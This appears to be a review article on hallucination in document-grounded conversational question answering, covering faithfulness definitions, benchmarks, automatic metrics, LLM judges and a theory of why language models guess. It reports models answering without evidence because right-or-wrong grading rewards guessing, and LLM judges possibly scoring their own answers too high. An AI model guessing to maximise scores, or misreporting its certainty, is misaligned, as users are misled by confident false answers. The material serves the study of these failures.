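# Hallucination and unfaithful answers when language models answer from documents in conversation

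## The task, and what counts as a faithful answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions from memory. But people often want the answer to come from a particular text, such as a product manual, an insurance policy, or web pages from a search. The model then receives that text along with the question. It may still make claims that the text does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. Users also tend to ask several questions in a row, with later ones depending on earlier ones. In *MTRAG-UN*, a set of test conversations from IBM Research, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) describe this multi-turn question answering over documents as a popular use of language models.

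A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a selection rule picks one. The program appends that token and repeats the computation until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

For a reply that draws on documents, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, write the probability of the next token as

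p_θ(y_m | x, z, y_1 … y_{m−1})

Here x is the conversation so far, z is a passage from the documents, y_1 to y_{m−1} are the tokens of the reply so far, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers set in training. The next token depends on both z and θ. The weights also store facts, known as parametric knowledge, and nothing in the formula restricts the next token to what the passage supports.

### From question to answer

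Suppose a museum's website has a page with just two sentences: "The museum is closed on Mondays. Entry is free for visitors under 18." A parent asks the museum's chatbot whether it opens on Monday, then what their 12-year-old daughter pays, and then, "And for me?"

The operator could paste a page this short straight into the model's input. Larger collections need a search step first. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of MTRAG-UN, describes a complete system with such a step. The system first cuts the documents into passages of 512 tokens. Neighbouring passages overlap by 100 tokens, so that a statement cut off at the edge of one may appear whole in the next. One of the collections, a cloud provider's technical documentation, has 8,578 documents and yields 72,442 passages.

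The next step is to write the search query. Katsis and colleagues tried sending the search engine the whole conversation, but it often kept returning the same passages. Sending only the user's latest turn worked better, but "And for me?" contains nothing to search for. It is a non-standalone question, one that makes no sense without the earlier turns. So a language model first rewrites the turn as a self-contained question. In their example, a user asks who runs Apple Inc. and then types "its address?", which the model rewrites as a question about the address of Apple Inc. The instructions for this step require minimal changes and forbid new concepts. For the museum, a good rewrite would be "What does entry to the museum cost for me?" Adding "as a student" would introduce an invented detail before the model starts answering.

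The search engine compares the query with the passages and returns the best matches. Some engines match words. Others use semantic search, which can find text of similar meaning even when few or no keywords match, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. Katsis and colleagues pass the top five passages to the answering model.

The final prompt consists of an instruction, the five passages retrieved for the new question, the earlier turns and the new question itself. The instruction is to give an answer of fewer than 150 words grounded in the documents, and to say "I do not have specific information" if they contain no answer. Earlier replies stay in the prompt, but the passages that supported them drop out unless the new search finds them again.

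Commercial products follow much the same plan with more steps. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search* documents a service that the company scheduled for shutdown in August 2026. The service rewrote the query, split a complex one into several searches, ran keyword and semantic search together, and re-ranked the results. By default it used passages of 800 tokens and gave the model up to 20 of them. The search tool that replaced it runs only if the model calls it, and the reply then includes citations to the files. Without a search, the answer is based on whatever is already in the conversation and the model's weights.

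An answer can therefore go wrong before the model starts writing. If the search returns the price list of a different museum, the model will mislead the user even if it reports those prices accurately.

### Four set-ups

In a closed-book set-up, the model gets the question but no documents. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts et al., 2020), which tested models this way to measure how much knowledge they had stored in their weights. *RAFT* (2024), a paper on training models for specialised document collections, extends the analogy by comparing a model with access to documents to a student sitting an open-book exam. If the model will only ever work with one company's files, the subject of the exam is also known in advance.

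In the simplest open-book setup, zero-shot answering with documents, the model gets an instruction, the text and the question, with no worked examples and no training on the particular task. If a search step finds the text, this is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A fine-tuned system is a model trained further on examples of the task.

These labels overlap confusingly because they mix two separate things, the text a model has and the training it has had. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAG as a fine-tuning method that joined a search component to a text generator. Katsis and colleagues use the same name for a search engine attached to general-purpose models that they prompt without fine-tuning. In the original closed-book experiments, Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their models to answer without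 documents. RAFT deliberately combines fine-tuning with retrieval by training the model on prompts that mix useful documents with irrelevant ones.

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2023) compares prompted models with a fine-tuned system, Fusion-in-Decoder. Fusion-in-Decoder had 220 million parameters and read 50 passages per question on the conversational dataset. The prompted models included two with 7 billion parameters, and all of them read four passages. Comparisons between the two set-ups need some care, because any difference in the results reflects model size and the number of passages read as well as training.

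### Faithful, correct, both or neither

An answer is faithful if the provided documents support it. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, turn this into a formal definition. Let K be the set of statements the model has been given and u its reply. Then u is faithful to K if and only if there is some non-empty subset Γ of K such that

Γ ⊨ u

The symbol ⊨ stands for entailment, which means that u must be true if every statement in Γ is true. A reply must rest on one or more statements.

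In the museum example, "No, it's closed on Mondays" follows from the first sentence alone. "Your daughter gets in free" follows from the second sentence and the fact that she is 12, which is not in K because the parent supplied it. Katsis and colleagues let a reply draw support from earlier turns as well as from passages, and the definition probably couldn't work in a conversation otherwise.

Neither sentence entails "An adult ticket costs €12" or "You will have to pay." Most readers would infer the second, because the mention of under-18s suggests that adults pay, but the museum might also admit pensioners free, and the parent might be one. Entailment is a stricter standard than reasonable inference. It also gives odd results when documents disagree, because in classical logic contradictory premises entail everything. Two pages with different opening days would then make any reply formally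 faithful, which is clearly not what Dziri and colleagues have in mind.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose a more forgiving test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement passes if an ordinary listener would agree with "According to [the source], [the statement]". The test applies to what a reply means in context. In their example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The reply, "he was 25 years old", is too vague to check by itself. In context, it means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released, and a passage with his date of birth and the album's release date supports that with a little arithmetic.

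"And for me?" is an unanswerable question, because the page contains no adult price. If the parent had asked what the two of them would pay together, the question would have been what Katsis and colleagues call partially answerable. The right response to an unanswerable question is an abstention, such as "I can't find an adult price; the page only covers visitors under 18." The first half of that reply is about the page and isn't entailed by any sentence on it. Dziri and colleagues handle this with a separate rule that when the knowledge lacks the answer, the system should admit it doesn't know and continue with what the knowledge does contain. Rosenthal and colleagues also distinguish underspecified questions, which are too vague to have a single clear meaning. The system should respond to these by asking the user what they meant.

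None of this settles whether the answer is true. An answer is correct if it is true in the world and responds to what the user asked, whether or not the documents support it. The two properties can come apart in either direction:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "It's closed on Mondays," and the museum does close on Mondays | The same reply, after the museum has begun opening on Mondays without updating its page |
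| Unfaithful | "Adults pay €12," and €12 is the price at the door, though the page has no adult price | The same reply, when the price at the door is €15 |

A correct reply can also be faithful in one part and unfaithful in another. Adlakha and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, where the band One Direction are from. The model answered London, England, which matched the reference answer and the passage in the prompt. It also mentioned Mullingar, a town in Ireland. The researchers accept the addition as true, but the passage doesn't support it, so they class the reply as correct but only partially faithful.

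A true statement that the source doesn't support is a problem mainly because a user with only the museum's page can't tell it from a false one (the two cells in the bottom row). Adlakha and colleagues add that faithful systems are easier to keep up to date, since changing the documents changes the answers. The drawback is that a faithful model repeats its source's mistakes (the top right cell). Rashkin and colleagues accept this and treat the quality of the source as a separate matter with its own measures. That seems sensible, as long as nobody takes a high faithfulness score to mean that the answers are true.

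Test results suggest that the two abilities are also distinct in practice. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests from Google, scored fifteen models separately on closed-book questions and on long answers that had to rest on a provided document. OpenAI's o3 beat Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus on closed-book questions, 57.1% to 30.6%, but trailed it with documents, 36.2% to 62.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 13 points on closed-book questions and trailed it by 5 with documents. Newer models have since replaced all of these. A model's scores on the two tests can't be compared directly, because the closed-book questions were chosen for their difficulty, but a single ability would be unlikely to produce such different rankings.

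The word "hallucination" covers both kinds of failure. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation research, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers kept that sense, so even a true statement could be a hallucination if the source did not contain it. As models grew more capable, many researchers began to use the word for anything false. The two senses conflict in one of the paper's examples, where a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while someone who studies general question answering might not.

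*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) uses a common distinction between factuality hallucinations, which contradict established world knowledge, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from a provided text. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source does not contain. "Yes, we're open on Monday" would be an intrinsic hallucination, and the €12 ticket would be an extrinsic one.

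Liu and colleagues propose replacing the older senses of hallucination with one definition. An evaluator states which body of facts counts as the truth and which source takes precedence when sources conflict, and any claim that is false by that standard is a hallucination. This usefully forces people to say what they are measuring, but it doesn't fully cover the older senses. If the museum's page is the only reference, the claim about the €12 ticket is unknown, neither true nor false, and Liu and colleagues do not automatically count unknown claims as hallucinations. Under Dziri and colleagues' definition, the same claim is unfaithful. A reported 40% cut in hallucinations could therefore mean quite different things under the two definitions.

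### Wizard of Wikipedia

Much of the early research on faithfulness in conversation relied on one dataset, *Wizard of Wikipedia*, built at Facebook (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018). Pairs of crowdworkers chatted about a topic such as Gouda cheese, commuting or Arnold Schwarzenegger. One, the apprentice, played a curious learner and could say anything. The other, the wizard, played a knowledgeable partner and could see text that the apprentice could not.

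Before each reply, the wizard saw the opening paragraphs of the top seven Wikipedia articles that a simple word-matching search found for the last two turns, along with the first ten sentences of the article on the original topic. The wizard clicked on the one sentence most relevant to the planned reply, or chose "no sentence used", and then wrote the reply. The aim was to replace the human wizard with a model later, and the wizard's task is close to that of a RAG system, which also writes a reply given a conversation and some retrieved text.

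Dinan and colleagues designed Wizard of Wikipedia for natural, open-ended chat rather than question answering. They told the wizards, the people who wrote the replies using Wikipedia text, not to parrot that text and to present knowledge in a fun and engaging way. Dziri and colleagues later found that most of these replies contain material that the wizard's chosen sentence does not support.

The collection has 22,311 dialogues on 1,365 topics, with 201,999 turns in total, or about nine per dialogue. Dinan and colleagues set aside 17,497 turns for testing. Roughly half are on topics that also occur in the training data, and the rest are on 58 topics that do not, so a model cannot reuse replies it has learned about the same topic.

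## How faithfulness is measured

Much of the work on measuring faithfulness also used Wizard of Wikipedia. Researchers first asked people to label replies, and they still judge automatic methods by agreement with human labels.

### Human labels

*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced BEGIN, a collection of 12,288 replies from four small language models. Annotators saw each reply with the previous turn and a piece of source text, and marked it as fully attributable to the source, not attributable, or generic, such as "Hello there!" In a pilot, the researchers also tried to separate replies that contradict the source from replies that add to it or wander off topic. They gave up because the boundaries were too hard to define, so the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations is harder to apply than it seems.

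Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, used a version with five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Museum example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The source supports the whole reply | "Visitors under 18 get in free" |
| Hallucination | The source doesn't support the reply, even if it is true | "Adults pay €12" |
| Partial hallucination | The source supports only part of it | "Under-18s get in free and adults pay €12" |
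| Generic | Vague, with no factual content | "Sounds good" |
| Uncooperative | Supported, but unhelpful at this point in the conversation | "The museum is closed on Mondays," when the user asked about prices |

These labels count opinions and personal experiences as hallucination. About half of the hallucinated replies in Wizard of Wikipedia were of this kind, so a high hallucination rate doesn't mean an equally high rate of false facts. The labels also count "I'm not sure about that" as generic, which is an awkward category for a reply that abstains when the source lacks the answer.

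Two linguists labelled 200 of the human-written replies in Wizard of Wikipedia and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Crowdworkers reached 0.75. The linguists found full or partial hallucinations in 62% of their sample, while the crowdworkers found them in 74.4% of a sample of 4,000. A random sample of 200 would rarely be that far off by chance, so the two groups probably applied the labels differently. Even with careful human labelling, the choice of annotators can change a hallucination rate by several points.

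Some agreement figures also depend on a loose definition of agreement. Katsis and colleagues had three annotators rate faithfulness from 1 to 4 and report 89.6% agreement. They count a case as agreement if two annotators gave the same mark and the third was within one point of it. Annotators who used only 3s and 4s would always agree under this rule, and the average marks in this study were above 3.

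### Word overlap

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so most studies also use automatic scores. The simplest ones count shared words. Let |u| be the number of words in the reply, |K| the number in the provided documents, and |u ∩ K| the number they share. Then

K-Precision = |u ∩ K| / |u|

K-Recall = |u ∩ K| / |K|

Knowledge F1 = 2 × K-Precision × K-Recall / (K-Precision + K-Recall) = 2|u ∩ K| / (|u| + |K|)

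Knowledge F1 was common in early work on conversation, but Adlakha and colleagues argue that it is unsuitable for question answering. A good reply often uses only a small part of a document, and Knowledge F1 penalises it for everything it leaves out. The museum's page has 13 words. The reply "Entry is free for visitors under 18" copies seven of them and gets a Knowledge F1 of 0.7. If the museum added 187 words about its history, the same reply would get 0.07. Its K-Precision, which Adlakha and colleagues propose instead, would stay at 1.

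Neither score registers what the words mean:

| Reply | Faithful? | K-Precision | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Entry is not free for visitors under 18" | No, it contradicts the page | 7/8 = 0.875 | 0.67 |
| "No, it's closed on Mondays" | Yes | 3/5 = 0.6 | 0.33 |
| "Your daughter gets in free" | Yes, given that she is 12 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0.11 |

The only false reply scores highest on both measures, because a single "not" lowers its score very little. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested eight automatic metrics on BEGIN, including some much more elaborate than word counts. The metrics tended to misjudge faithful replies that paraphrased the source heavily and unfaithful ones that borrowed its vocabulary. They also worked substantially worse when the source text was longer, which is a problem when the source is a manual.

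### Question-based checks and entailment classifiers

*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) tries to compare facts instead of words. The method picks out a piece of information in a reply and generates a question to which that piece is the answer. A second model then answers the question from the source. For "Adults pay €12", the question might be "How much do adults pay?" The museum's page doesn't answer this question, so the claim fails. Earlier methods of this type compared the answers from the reply and the source word by word. Q² uses a natural language inference model, which is trained to decide whether one text entails another, so "twelve euros" can match "€12".

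The result depends on which questions the program generates. From "Entry is not free for visitors under 18" it could generate "For whom is entry not free?" A question-answering model that overlooks the "not" might then pick "visitors under 18" from the page, and the contradiction would go undetected.

An entailment classifier takes the whole reply and the source together, without using questions. Dziri and colleagues trained one, FaithCritic, while building FaithDial, a version of Wizard of Wikipedia in which workers rewrote unfaithful replies. FaithCritic's 34,000 training examples are hallucinated replies from the original conversations and faithful replies, many of them the rewrites. It classified 86.5% of test examples from the same data correctly, but only 71.6% of BEGIN. About 70% of the replies in BEGIN are unattributable, so a program that labeled every reply unfaithful would be right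 about as often.

The same study allows a direct comparison of the two methods. It trained T5, a small language model from Google, once on Wizard of Wikipedia and once on FaithDial. Human annotators found hallucinations in 55.8% of the first model's replies and 23.2% of the second's. FaithCritic flagged 46.5% and 4.3%, which overstated the improvement, probably because the second model had learned to write like the rewritten replies and FaithCritic had learned to classify such replies as faithful. Q² understated the improvement, with scores rising only from 75.2 to 79.5 out of 100. Dziri and colleagues suspect that it handles partial hallucinations poorly.

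### LLM judges

The most flexible option is to ask a language model to judge whether an answer is faithful. Adlakha and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decide, yes or no, whether a reply used only the knowledge in the passage. RAGAS, a popular set of metrics for RAG systems, includes a faithfulness score. A model splits the answer into separate claims and checks each against the passages, and the score is the share of claims that the passages support.

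The answer "Your daughter gets in free, and an adult ticket costs €12" contains one supported claim and one unsupported claim, so it scores 0.5. This score is more informative than a yes or no, but adding other supported claims raises it without correcting the error. If the model also says that the museum closes on Mondays, which the document supports, the score rises to 0.67 even though the parent is still misled about the price.

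### How well the scores agree with people

Adlakha and colleagues tested these methods against human labels on 544 answers from four models released in 2022 and 2023, each given a passage relevant to the question. Annotators marked each answer as fully, partially or not supported, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.71. The researchers counted only fully supported answers as faithful. They compared the methods with the human labels using Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings match on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation.

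| Method | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.55 |
| K-Precision | 0.50 |
| Q² | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.24 |
| FaithCritic | 0.11 |
| Knowledge F1 | −0.10 |

K-Precision, which counts how many of an answer's words appear in the passage, did almost as well as GPT-4 and much better than the methods designed to fix the problems with word counting. This is probably largely because of the kinds of errors in the sample. Only about 80 of the 544 answers were not fully supported. Answers with no support were generally short inventions, such as "1835" in reply to a question about pencils, and word counting easily catches a date that appears nowhere in the passage. The partially supported answers mostly followed the passage's wording with small changes, which are much harder for K-Precision to detect. If newer models make fewer crude errors and more subtle ones, K-Precision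 should do worse on them than it did here.

FaithCritic did poorly because it was trained on open-ended chat, and Adlakha and colleagues conclude that classifiers of this kind don't carry over well to question answering. Even the GPT-4 judge agreed only moderately with people. Both judges are now obsolete, so these figures don't show how well current LLM judges perform.

Katsis and colleagues ran a similar check for MTRAG, on multi-turn conversations. Their annotators rated answers by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for faithfulness and other qualities, and chose the answer they preferred from pairs. The correlation with these preferences was 0.33 for an LLM judge that compared each answer with a human-written reference, 0.24 for a composite of three automatic similarity scores that also used the reference, and 0.01 for RAGAS faithfulness.

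Katsis and colleagues report that RAGAS correlated well with the human marks for faithfulness specifically, which is what it is supposed to measure. But people choosing between two answers also care about whether the answer is complete and on topic, so a developer who picks a system by its faithfulness score alone could easily end up with one that users don't prefer.

### Scoring an abstention

"I do not have specific information" is the right reply to an unanswerable question, but it contains nothing that a passage could support. On MTRAG's 55 unanswerable questions, the human-written reference replies averaged only 0.18 on RAGAS faithfulness. GPT-4o, which usually tried to answer anyway, averaged 0.19. The judge that uses reference replies gave GPT-4o a higher score, 0.66.

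Katsis and colleagues therefore first ask another LLM judge whether the reply is an abstention, and then apply this rule, where φ is the score from whichever metric they are using:

| | The model answers fully or partly | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable or partially answerable question | φ | 0 |
| Unanswerable question | 0 | 1 |

Under the rule, the reference replies average 0.87 on the unanswerable questions and GPT-4o averages 0.20. Each unanswerable question now earns either 0 or 1, so 0.87 means that the abstention judge recognised an abstention in 48 of 55 reference replies. This is lower than the judge's overall accuracy, which was above 97%. The judge may be less accurate on these questions, or some of the human writers may have included a partial answer.

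Under this rule, a model that abstains on an answerable question gets 0, while one that gives a half-supported answer gets partial credit. The overall average also depends on the mix of questions. In MTRAG, unanswerable questions make up less than 7% of those scored, so a model that never abstains loses less than 7 points out of 100 from the average. Assessing abstention therefore requires looking at the unanswerable questions separately.

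### Bias in the judges

LLM judges can have systematic preferences unrelated to faithfulness. Katsis and colleagues adapted a general-purpose judge from the chat benchmark MT-Bench and found that it favoured machine-written text over the human references. It had a weak negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.17).

The main judge combined four models from different developers by taking the median of their scores. This median is the average of the middle two scores, so one extreme score has little influence. That was a sensible precaution because all four models were also among those being tested and scored their own answers.

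In the 2026 follow-up, MTRAG-UN, Rosenthal and colleagues replaced one of the judges, the proprietary GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-OSS-120B. Its weights are public, so other researchers can rerun exactly the same judge years later. The team repeated the comparison with human ratings and found agreement unchanged or slightly better. But GPT-OSS-120B was also one of the models tested, and it got the best scores. General agreement with human ratings doesn't rule out that it scores its own answers slightly too high, and the study didn't test for that separately.

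Another approach is to give the judge less to decide. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (October 2026), Zhang, Peng and colleagues ask their judge only whether a reply matches a known answer, fails to match it, or declines to answer. They don't show the judge the document, and they tell it not to use outside knowledge. The judge doesn't have to decide whether the document supports the reply, because the researchers arranged the documents so that they already know this.

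### Testing the same question twice

All the measures so far score one reply against one set of documents. Zhang and colleagues argue that a faithful model should also change its behaviour when the evidence changes, which these measures miss. They define faithfulness over a pair of contexts for each question q with a known answer a. The sufficient context c⁺ contains the answer, and the insufficient context c⁻ is nearly identical but lacks a key piece of it. The model should answer correctly from c⁺ and abstain on c⁻.

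In the museum example, c⁺ would be the whole page, and c⁻ would be the same page without the sentence about under-18s. The parent asks what their daughter pays in both cases. A model that always answers can do very well on ordinary answerable questions, and one that always abstains gets full marks on unanswerable ones, but both score zero on pairs.

Write y⁺ for the reply to c⁺ and y⁻ for the reply to c⁻, and let each be correct (C), wrong (W) or an abstention (IDK, for "I don't know"). The main measures are

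Over-answering = P(y⁻ is C or W)

Over-abstention = P(y⁺ is IDK)

Leakage = P(y⁻ is C)

Strict accuracy = P(y⁺ is C and y⁻ is IDK)

Leakage is the share of cases in which the model gives the known answer although the evidence for it is gone, presumably from memory.

Adlakha and colleagues had earlier given models the same questions with a relevant and an irrelevant passage, but they reported the two abstention rates separately. They took the irrelevant passage from below the thousandth search result, so it was fairly easy to reject. Zhang and colleagues instead remove only the key evidence from a passage. For example, one passage states that compulsory schooling began "in Massachusetts in 1852", and the insufficient version omits only those four words. Their benchmark has 3,344 such pairs. Two postgraduate students checked the pairs that a language model had rewritten and discarded any in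 which the answer could still be found.

They tested 39 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, the newest from April 2026, counting the same model with and without written-out reasoning as two. Thirty-five of them over-answered more than they over-abstained. The table gives averages for some of the models:

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
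| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, without reasoning | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6% | 7.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |

A fairly small model got the best result. Reasoning helped that model but badly hurt Qwen3.6-27B, which answered without sufficient evidence more than half the time when it reasoned first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn to guess when training rewards only correct final answers, but they did not test this. The benchmark left out the strongest proprietary models, so it doesn't show how those behave in late 2026.

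Zhang and colleagues stress that strict accuracy is lower than accuracy on either context alone, but that has to be true of any score that requires two successes. At least for the stronger models, multiplying the two separate accuracies gives nearly the same figure as strict accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly from 72.8% of the sufficient contexts and abstained on 67.4% of the insufficient ones. The product is 49.1%, and the model's strict accuracy was 49.5%. Pairing does make the comparison between the two contexts fair, because the questions are equally hard on both sides.

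Some of the contexts are counterfactual, meaning that they state something false about the world. These contexts help check that leakage comes from memory, because their "known answer" is false and a model can't have memorised it. One version of Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers had trained only on answerable questions, almost never abstained. With the evidence removed, it still produced the known answer 30% of the time when that answer was true, and 1.8% of the time when it was counterfactual.

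This measure can also miss unsupported claims, because the judge accepts a correct answer with "harmless extra explanation" without checking that explanation against the document. It would probably pass the answer about One Direction, despite the unsupported mention of Mullingar. Long answers still need to be checked claim by claim.

The pairs mattered more in training. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for answering from sufficient contexts and abstaining on insufficient ones. In one run, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on answerable questions that needed several passages and unanswerable questions that needed only one. It then abstained on 62% of answerable single-passage questions and answered 63% of unanswerable multi-passage ones. It had apparently learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking for evidence. When they trained it on both a sufficient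 and an insufficient context for every question, strict accuracy rose from 30% to 61% on multi-passage questions and from 40% to 75% on single-passage ones.

The balance between abstentions and answers in the training examples also mattered. Training only on abstentions reduced strict accuracy to zero, while two Llama models trained only on answers answered almost every question. An even mix gave the best or nearly the best results and had little effect on scores in general tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following.

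## Why models invent facts when they answer from memory

If a closed-book model is asked when a small local museum opened, it may give an exact date that is wrong. There is no document to compare the answer with, so a hallucination here means a plausible but false statement.

Developers train these models in two stages, and both can encourage false answers, for different reasons. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers use example conversations and rewards for good replies to turn the base model into an assistant.

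### Facts without a pattern

The main mathematical result of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is that a base model would make things up even if every sentence in its training text were true. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, which birthdays don't. If the training text never gives a particular person's birthday, the model still learns that a date should follow "was born on", but the text gives it no basis for choosing one date over another.

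The proof links generating statements to judging them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random picks from E. The model's own probabilities can serve as answers to this test, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Write err_iiv for the error rate on this "Is-It-Valid" test, and err for the probability that the model generates a false statement. Then

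err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could predict the text better just by scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down.

The model can fail the test in two ways, and each adds to err. First, it may put a false statement above the threshold. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much. Second, it may put valid statements below the threshold. If these make up a share m of the training text, they make up m/2 of the test. A calibrated model generates statements below the threshold about m of the time. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that,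 since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false.

The bound is nearly exact for a single unseen birthday. One date is true and 364 are false, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the test rejects every date, including the true one, and err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

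How often this happens depends on how many of the facts people ask about are missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate the missing share with a method dating back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, roughly 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays never appeared. A base model should get at least about that many wrong. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing, and the model may have memorised all of them.

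A follow-up paper in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, states the full result. If sr is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training examples and every question has |E| wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The correction terms are not always small. If 20% of birthdays are seen once and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is 19% with a billion training examples but only 8% with a million. Country capitals appear many times in training data, so sr is zero and the formula sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship between facts seen once, calibration and hallucination.

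### How far the bound reaches

The result about rare facts assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. Real facts are usually a little more predictable. The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that people ask the same kinds of questions that appear in it. Kalai and colleagues plausibly expect more errors when these two assumptions fail, so these assumptions matter less than the one about random answers.

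Calibration is the bigger restriction, because the bound applies to base models, while the chatbots people use have been through post-training, which can make them less calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Under the same formula, a model that never made errors would have a large δ. So the theorem explains where the tendency comes from, but not how much of it developers can remove.

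Some researchers think hallucination can't be fully eliminated. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) treats it as an inevitable result of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The paper relies on a proof by Xu and colleagues that no computable model can learn every computable function. Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a program that answers from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't very useful. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can trivially avoid hallucination by abstaining on every input, and studies how much a system can answer while still avoiding errors. The two positions seem closer than they first appear, because Xu and colleagues' result concerns models that have to answer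 everything.

The theory has more trouble explaining invented references. A published book or article usually appears in many places, including catalogues, CVs and other papers' bibliographies, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may represent this kind of information poorly. They give the same explanation for letter counting, where DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Models read tokens instead of letters, and DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, gets the right answer of one. As the paper says, these extra errors don't contradict the theory, which only sets a lower bound on the error rate. But they do mean that the share of facts seen once is a poor guide to how often models invent references.

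*Innovation* (2026) describes the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala as defining hallucination as any statement absent from the training text, whether or not it is true. The bound also holds under this definition, because every false statement is absent from a collection that contains only true ones.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of making up a date, but most tests give no credit for that answer.

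Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. The expected score is p for answering and 0 for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, for some t between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

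p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
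| 70% | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 |

(The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, and the *Nature* version corrects it.)

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real user chats from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, while a reply that doesn't help the user, which probably includes "I don't know", gets 3 or 4.

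They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without telling the models how they would be graded:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

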